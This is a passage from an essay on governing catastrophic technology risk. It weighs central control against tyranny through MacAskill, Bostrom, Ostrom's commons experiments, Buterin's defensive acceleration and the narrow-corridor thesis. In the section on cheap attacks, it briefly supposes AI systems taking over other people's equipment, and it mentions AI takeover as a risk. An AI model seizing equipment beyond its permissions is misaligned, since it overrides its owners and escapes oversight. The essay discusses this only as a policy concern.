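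Central control of AI could increase the danger of a coup. A government that put all advanced AI work into one closely guarded project might end the race between companies, but it would also give a few people sole access to the technology. Automating the Panopticon's monitoring stations would carry a similar risk, because it would remove human officers who could refuse to help a tyrant or tell the public what they had seen.

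### Whether good values would arrive unaided

A well-meaning authority could also do lasting harm if it fixed today's values in place and they were seriously wrong. In *Better Futures*, an essay series published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this would lose most of what the future could offer.

In "No Easy Eutopia", he and Fin Moorhouse argue that the best futures are a narrow target, because one great moral mistake can spoil a society that is admirable in other ways, as slavery did. Suppose a future's value is the product of ten things that people have to get right. If they get each 80 per cent right, the future is worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the best possible. If the ten things add rather than multiply, the same future is worth 80 per cent of the best one, and muddling through looks much more attractive.

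MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would eventually agree on the right values, or act on them if they did. People with different aims could still bargain, each giving up what they cared about less, but only while several groups have the power to bargain and do not resort to threats. On this view, cultural change by itself does not reliably improve values, and seizing power to improve them would destroy the conditions for compromise.

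In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that choices made this century may last. People could make them last by building permanent institutions, living much longer, passing on their values exactly to their successors, or altering their own minds. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he imagines a religious zealot who chooses to have unshakeable certainty. He estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to have causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He isn't confident about this, and no data could yet confirm such an estimate.

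In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argued that MacAskill's earlier work on the subject had confused two ways values could become locked in. An immortal power might take over the world and forbid all deviation, or competition with nobody in charge might leave only the values that spread best. If Hanson is right, preventing tyranny would protect people from only the first.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* presents MacAskill's remedies only as potential actions. One is to make important commitments explicitly temporary. A fixed expiry date, which the SRI team's transitional controls lacked, would help if someone outside the government could enforce it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, finds his main arguments surprisingly robust but warns that many of the remedies may have no effect.

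### Do narrow powers stay narrow?

Bostrom's argument supports policing only those acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The global authority it supports would need to make states cooperate only on the gravest problems between them. He does not say whether the benefits of such control outweigh the danger of tyranny. But he can fairly argue that a world without control may also lose its chance to improve, since people struggling to survive after a catastrophe have little room to experiment with better values.

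Suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns protects people less than it seems to. In a 2013 Pew survey, 98 per cent of Nigerians said that society should not accept homosexuality. A system built to suppress whatever 99 per cent of people strongly oppose could easily suppress a harmless minority. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that perfect enforcement would have prevented some reforms, because Americans could hardly have come to accept same-sex relationships if the police had stopped every one of them. Restricting the system to preventing mass killing would avoid this problem, but that restriction would have to come from law, not from how many people disapproved.

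Powers can spread beyond their first purpose. In January 2021, Singapore's government disclosed that police could obtain data from its Covid-19 contact-tracing programme, although ministers had said that only contact tracers would use it. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movement, to stop them from protesting about frozen deposits. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Julian Sanchez imagines home cameras that officials switch on only with a warrant and use lawfully for many years. He warns that this system would be hard to dismantle if power passed to people who wanted to misuse it.

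In both cases somebody set a limit afterwards. Singapore's parliament restricted police use of the data to serious crimes, and the Chinese authorities punished five officials. Some powers stay close to their original purpose. Chemical weapons inspectors have not become a general police force, probably because they inspect governments, which can refuse to cooperate if the inspectors go too far. An individual wearing a camera could not refuse. These examples do not show how often powers spread, because misuse is reported more often than restraint.

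### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Suppose control lowers the chance of catastrophe by *c* percentage points and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by *t* points. If a catastrophe would destroy everything of value and a tyranny would destroy a share *s* of it, control is worth having when *c* > *t* × *s*.

If control removes 5 points of catastrophe risk and adds 8 points of tyranny risk, it passes at a share of 0.5 but fails at 0.7, because the added tyranny risk counts for 4 points in the first case and 5.6 in the second. The break-even share is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625.

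The 5 points could come from a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable to lone attackers, combined with policing that would halve the risk if it is. On the earlier assumption that the number of attackers needed could fall anywhere across six powers of ten, the police would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attackers to halve the risk. Stopping 99 per cent would remove only a third of the risk, or 3.3 points, and control would then fail at any share above about 0.41.

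The case for control is weaker if civilisation could recover from the catastrophe. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold, 15 per cent of humanity killed, would leave more than six billion people alive. If the catastrophe destroyed half of all value, removing 5 points of risk would be worth 2.5 points, less than the 4 points lost to tyranny at a share of 0.5.

The share also depends on how long the tyranny lasts. Caplan's estimate covers regimes that last a thousand years or more. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a thousand-year regime would take up 0.1 per cent of that time, so 8 points of extra risk would count as 0.008 points. Caplan thinks a permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats that as a serious possibility. If that is right, the share would be above 1, and control would have to remove more than 8 points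 of risk to justify adding 8.

Nobody can estimate any of these inputs well. The chance of catastrophe depends on inventions that nobody has made, and the added risk of tyranny depends on institutions that have never existed. That added risk could be negative if Bostrom is right that a careful early system might forestall a harsher one. Historians can tell us what past tyrannies did to people, but how bad a permanent one would be is partly a moral judgement. If *c* and *t* could be anywhere from 1 to 20 points, and *s* anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the result ranges from a gain of 19.9 points to a loss of 19.

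Small measures are easier to judge. Suppose better tracking of dangerous pathogens cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and raised the risk of lasting tyranny by 0.01 points. The tracking would be worth having unless lasting tyranny was more than ten times as bad as losing everything.

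## Arrangements that join enforcement to shared norms

Tracking dangerous pathogens takes officials with the power to inspect laboratories and scientists who think the inspections are worthwhile and don't work around them. Some writers conclude from cases like this that central control and cultural change each fail without the other, and so are not real alternatives. Much of the best evidence for this view comes from Elinor Ostrom, who spent decades studying people who shared a pasture, forest or canal without causing the ruin Hardin had predicted.

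In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared long-lasting arrangements in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines with others that had failed. She found that the lasting ones had most of these features, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
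- The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups manage local matters within bigger organisations.

About half of Ostrom's principles concern enforcement, and the rest concern making rules that people will accept. She drew them from a limited number of cases, but Michael Cox and colleagues checked them against 91 studies in 2010 and found them well supported.

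### Cows on the alp

One of Ostrom's main examples is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Families owned their fields and gardens but shared the summer pastures, forests, wasteland, irrigation channels and paths. In 1483 the residents formed an association to regulate some of these commons. Outsiders who bought land in the village gained no right to use the commons unless the villagers admitted them as members. A 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, so a family could not profit by buying extra animals just for the summer.

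This rule was easy to enforce. Herdsmen tended all the cows together and had to count them at the start, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many it had sent. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of each fine. The citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners elected the association's officials. Netting found that the land had stayed productive for centuries and that the rule of 1517 was still in force.

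These villages also faced the population problem that worried Hardin. Until the nineteenth century, the people of Törbel kept their numbers down through late marriage, celibacy, long gaps between births and emigration. In the Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, rights to the commons belonged to households, so a large family gained nothing from its size. No household could split without the village's permission. Ostrom reports population growth of only 0.025 per cent a year from 1721 to 1846, although historians have found that infanticide was common in parts of Japan at the time. Most of these villages hired patrols to look for people using the commons out of season. A patrolman might let an occasional offender off for some cash and sake, but the written penalties rose to very high levels.

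Governments have sometimes managed commons worse than the people who used them. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares grassland in neighbouring parts of Mongolia, Russia and China. Mongolia let herders keep their shared pastures and move between them with the seasons, and about a tenth of the land was degraded. Russia had settled its herders on state collectives, and about three-quarters was degraded. China had also used collectives and later divided the pasture among households, and more than a third was degraded. The three areas may have differed in other ways, such as the number of animals. In Nepal, engineers replaced five farmer-built irrigation systems with a single government one, which never supplied water reliably to more than two of the villages. The designers had not studied the farmers' rules for sharing the water.

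### Talk, fines and both

Field studies cannot easily separate the effects of penalties and trust. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested the two separately and together. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that promises are only words without a sword to enforce them.

In the experiments, each of eight people received 10 or 25 tokens in every round. A token earned 5 cents in an outside job. In the shared resource, a token earned 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent for every token the group put in. The group did best with 36 tokens in the resource. Each token then earned 14 cents, 9 cents more than in the job, for a total gain of $3.24. But each person acting alone had a reason to add tokens until the total reached 64. At that point each token earned only 2 cents more than in the job, and the total gain fell to $1.28, about 40 per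 cent of the maximum.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports experiments that tested several ways of changing how well groups manage a shared resource. When people could neither talk nor fine one another, groups whose members had 10 tokens each achieved 37 per cent of the maximum gain, and groups whose members had 25 tokens each did slightly worse than if they had left the resource alone.

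| What people with 25 tokens each could do | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | −3% |
| Fine one another without talking | 39% |
| Talk before every round, without fines | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Agree on their own system of fines | 93% |

These figures leave out the fines and the fees people paid to impose them. Some people who had been fined took revenge on members they suspected. With fees and fines subtracted, groups that could not talk were no better off than before, while groups that had talked once still achieved 69 per cent.

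Talk worked partly because people felt bound by their promises and scolded anyone who broke them. One participant complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", although nobody knew who it was. When people who talked had 10 tokens each, they achieved nearly the maximum and broke their agreements only 5 per cent of the time. With 25 tokens each, they broke them 13 per cent of the time. Promises alone worked less well in these experiments when each person could do more damage, which is discouraging for the hope that norms alone can restrain powerful technology.

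The 93 per cent comes from four of the six groups that could design their own fines. The other two adopted no fines, broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time and achieved only 56 per cent. The four successful groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not explain the whole difference. Even so, talk and fines together did better than either alone. These fines did not displace goodwill as the one in Haifa seems to have done, perhaps because people had agreed on what the fines were for.

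### Would people choose penalties?

In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between a community with penalties and one without. They divided 84 people into groups of twelve for thirty rounds. In each round, everyone chose a community, received 20 tokens and decided how many to give to its common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the community's members. If all twelve chose the same community, a person who gave one token got back only 0.13 of it, so a selfish person would give nothing. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, and members of the community with penalties could spend one to take three from another member or to give that member one.

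Only about a third of participants chose the community with penalties at first, but 93 per cent did in the last round. Its members gave an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the 52 they would have earned if they had all given everything and punished nobody. The few who remained in the other community gave an average of 3.2 tokens and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. The replication met all their success criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford, 36 per cent of people still chose to go without penalties in the last round, and people who chose penalties there and in Warsaw did not clearly earn more. The pandemic forced the team to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi that would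 have tested whether the result holds outside Europe.

This result may not hold everywhere. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported on a similar game in 16 cities, where players could fine one another but could not change groups. Players contributed an average of about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities, players often fined the most generous members of their group. This was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and fewer people disapproved of tax evasion and fare-dodging.

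A central authority can help prevent the punishment of generous members. In an experiment by the economist Ernst Fehr and a colleague, generous members were almost never punished when judges made the decisions. A shared norm about how much to give seemed to guide both giving and punishing. The judges were useful where people already largely agreed on what counted as cheating, which fits the view that control and culture need each other.

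### From neighbours to states and lone attackers

According to Ostrom and colleagues, most known successes involve groups within a single country. They expect agreement to be harder to reach when a resource is large and complex and its users have very different interests. Ostrom (2002) still listed the effects of group size and of differences among members as theoretical puzzles.

States lack several of Törbel's advantages. The village could keep outsiders off its pasture, but nobody can stop a country from using the atmosphere. The Swiss authorities recognised the village's rules, whereas no higher government backs an agreement between great powers. Villages can also learn from one another's mistakes. Ostrom and colleagues argue that when many groups try different rules side by side, they are much less likely to ruin every resource in a region. Everyone shares one atmosphere, so a single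 bad rule for managing it could harm everyone.

States have nevertheless managed some shared dangers. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stay out, and a fund helps poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement. But protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than disarmament, because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available and cheating brought no military advantage.

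A lone attacker is harder to deal with in this way. Ostrom and colleagues think cooperation can spread if not too many people are purely selfish at the start. A group can survive a few cheats because the damage grows gradually. In the token game, if seven people keep an agreement to put in 4.5 tokens each and the eighth puts in all 25, the group still achieves 68 per cent of the maximum gain. If the eighth person instead used a weapon that destroyed the whole resource, the others' restraint would save nothing, and a fine would not deter someone who was willing to die. Ostrom's methods are therefore much better suited to Bostrom's Type-2b cases, in which many people each do slight damage, than to his Type-1 cases.

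Communities also need time to learn. Daniel DeCaro and colleagues had 288 students manage a simulated resource, after some had experienced lax or abusive enforcement. Groups benefited from these failures if they had guidance on restorative justice, which tries to repair harm and bring offenders back into the group. A civilisation might not get to learn from failure the way a village learns from a bad season, because its first mistake with a very destructive technology could destroy it.

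### The third attractor

Daniel Schmachtenberger wants a solution that would work for the whole world. He is a founder of the Consilience Project, which publishes essays on threats to civilisation. In Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a pair of interviews, he starts from the claim that technology is exponentially increasing people's power to create and destroy. Companies and states compete, and any that holds back may lose to a less careful rival. He calls this a multipolar trap, and Hardin's herders are a simple example. Schmachtenberger expects the competition to end in some kind of chaotic breakdown if nobody coordinates it, but he expects oppression if governments build controls strong enough to prevent that.

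He calls these outcomes "attractors", a mathematical term for states that a system moves towards from many different starting points. A third attractor would have to avoid both. His argument is a useful warning against solving one problem by creating the other, but it would be stronger with an estimate of how quickly the world is moving towards either. Eighty-one years after Hiroshima, neither a global breakdown nor a world tyranny has occurred. Societies may be able to stay between the two for a long time, or they may just have been lucky so far.

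Schmachtenberger recommends better education, better public reasoning and new forms of government that draw on many people's knowledge, and he rejects benevolent dictatorship. He borrows the anthropologist Marvin Harris's distinction between a society's technology, its institutions and its values, and thinks all three have to change together. He has also praised Taiwan's use of digital tools in government. In 2015 officials there used software called Polis to collect opinions on how to regulate Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted on other people's but could not reply to them, which discouraged quarrels. The software grouped people who voted alike and identified statements with support in every group, and the government used several of these in its new rules.

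Taiwan's government could ignore the results, and no one in the taxi dispute was trying to cause mass destruction. Schmachtenberger is much less specific about who would stop a state or laboratory that rejected the public's conclusions. An authority strong enough to do so everywhere would create the danger of oppression he wants to avoid, but without one the competition could continue. He also leaves open how rival states would move towards such a system while they still feared each other. The third attractor therefore describes what a solution would have to achieve more than how to achieve it.

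### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin hopes to reduce the need for a strong authority by making attacks harder. Fortune (2023) reported that his 2023 essay on defensive technology was a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) develops the idea into a programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The technologies he favours should protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

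He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict followed by rule by the strongest, perhaps someone who first gained power by offering protection. He rejects Bostrom's freedom tags because the central authority may itself be the source of the danger. His example is Covid-19, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research, though scientists still dispute this. He also blames the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that the virus spread through the air.

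Buterin imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and cheap pocket testers detect the virus. The outbreak ends after 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask when a tester finds the virus nearby and to stay at home if infected. He gives no figures for transmission, but reasonable ones make the scenario plausible. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect six others, and filtered air reduces this to 1.8. If the 60 per cent who follow the advice cut their own transmission by 80 per cent, each case leads to 1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.94 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. Getting 60 per cent of people to keep this norm is much easier than persuading every potential attacker not to attack.

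Buterin's programme is close to what Bostrom has called "differential technological development" since 2002. Bostrom wants to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, and both can shorten a period of danger. If a new weapon would arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, the world would be exposed for five years. With a 4 per cent chance of disaster in each of those years, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. Delaying the weapon by two years and getting the defence three years sooner would eliminate this period of exposure. Buterin mostly wants to speed up defence. He argues that slowing technology in general would delay its benefits and would not last, because those who secretly went ahead would gain an advantage. Either approach requires someone to judge in advance which technologies protect people, which is hard when the same laboratory methods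 can improve a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

Defences also need funding. Clean air in a public building protects people who paid nothing towards it, so people may wait for others to pay. Buterin proposes new ways to fund such projects, including one in which jurors compare a sample of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest. In the nineteenth century, cities built sewers to protect people from cholera and paid for them with compulsory local taxes. This required a central authority, but it interfered with people's lives much less than having to wear cameras round their necks would.

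### When attack is cheaper than defence

Defensive technology helps less when attackers can easily find an unprotected target. Suppose anyone could build a city-destroying bomb for $1,000, and protecting one city cost $1 billion a year. Protecting a thousand cities would cost $1 trillion a year, and an attacker could still choose an unprotected one. Bostrom suggests that there may be no possible technology that protects against nuclear weapons, in which case an easy way to make them would leave the world permanently vulnerable. Defense is more promising against diseases and software attacks, because one ventilation system protects against many viruses and one software update can protect millions of computers.

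Replying to critics who think superintelligent AI could arrive before the defences are ready, Buterin first proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems do. He would consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI system took over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. He admits that liability would not restrain armies. It also has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt long before it finished paying for a catastrophe.

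If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. Each authorisation would apply to every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. This is central control, although it would apply to machines in data centres rather than to people, and would do little until an emergency. It would also need the countries that make and use the chips to agree, and governments failed to reach that kind of agreement in 1946. Buterin calls both measures temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

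### The narrow corridor

Even Buterin's chips would need an authority that people could trust and restrain. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain how societies have restrained their governments. They argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong.

Without a strong state, people face violence or live in what Acemoglu and Robinson call a "cage of norms". The Tiv of Nigeria, for example, might accuse anyone who became too powerful of witchcraft. This helped prevent tyranny but also kept the Tiv from building larger institutions. A state that is much stronger than society becomes despotic, as Acemoglu and Robinson think China's has been for most of its history. In the narrow corridor between these conditions, citizens can hold the state to account and therefore let it do more. They have to increase their own power as the state's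 grows. In ancient Athens, reformers built stronger public institutions and also let citizens vote to exile an overly powerful politician for ten years.

On this view, a country could accept much closer policing of laboratories if courts, journalists and voters improved their oversight of the police to match. This proposal is more definite than the third attractor because it identifies who should restrain the authority.

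Historians have reasons to doubt parts of this account. Acemoglu and Robinson trace European liberty to a mix of Roman administration and Germanic tribal assemblies. Medieval historians have long questioned whether the Germanic tribes shared a political tradition, partly because much of the early evidence comes from Tacitus, a Roman who may never have visited them. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel gives more weight to the fact that no empire reunited Europe after Rome fell, which left European rulers competing with one another. The description of China as despotic is also too simple. William Rowe found that merchant guilds ran many public services in nineteenth-century Hankou, and the imperial government collected a much smaller share of national income in tax than Britain's did.

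The theory is also hard to test because nobody has a good independent measure of a society's strength. If a country is placed in the corridor mainly because its people are free, the corridor cannot explain their freedom. The examples still make it plausible that strong states need strong citizens, but they do not show how strong either must be.

Acemoglu and Robinson mainly study how a state and its own citizens restrain each other. A world authority would need a world public that could restrain it, and Niebuhr thought the ties between peoples were too weak even to support such an authority. Such a balance also takes time to build. England's parliament and crown struggled over their powers for centuries, whereas Bostrom fears that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond.
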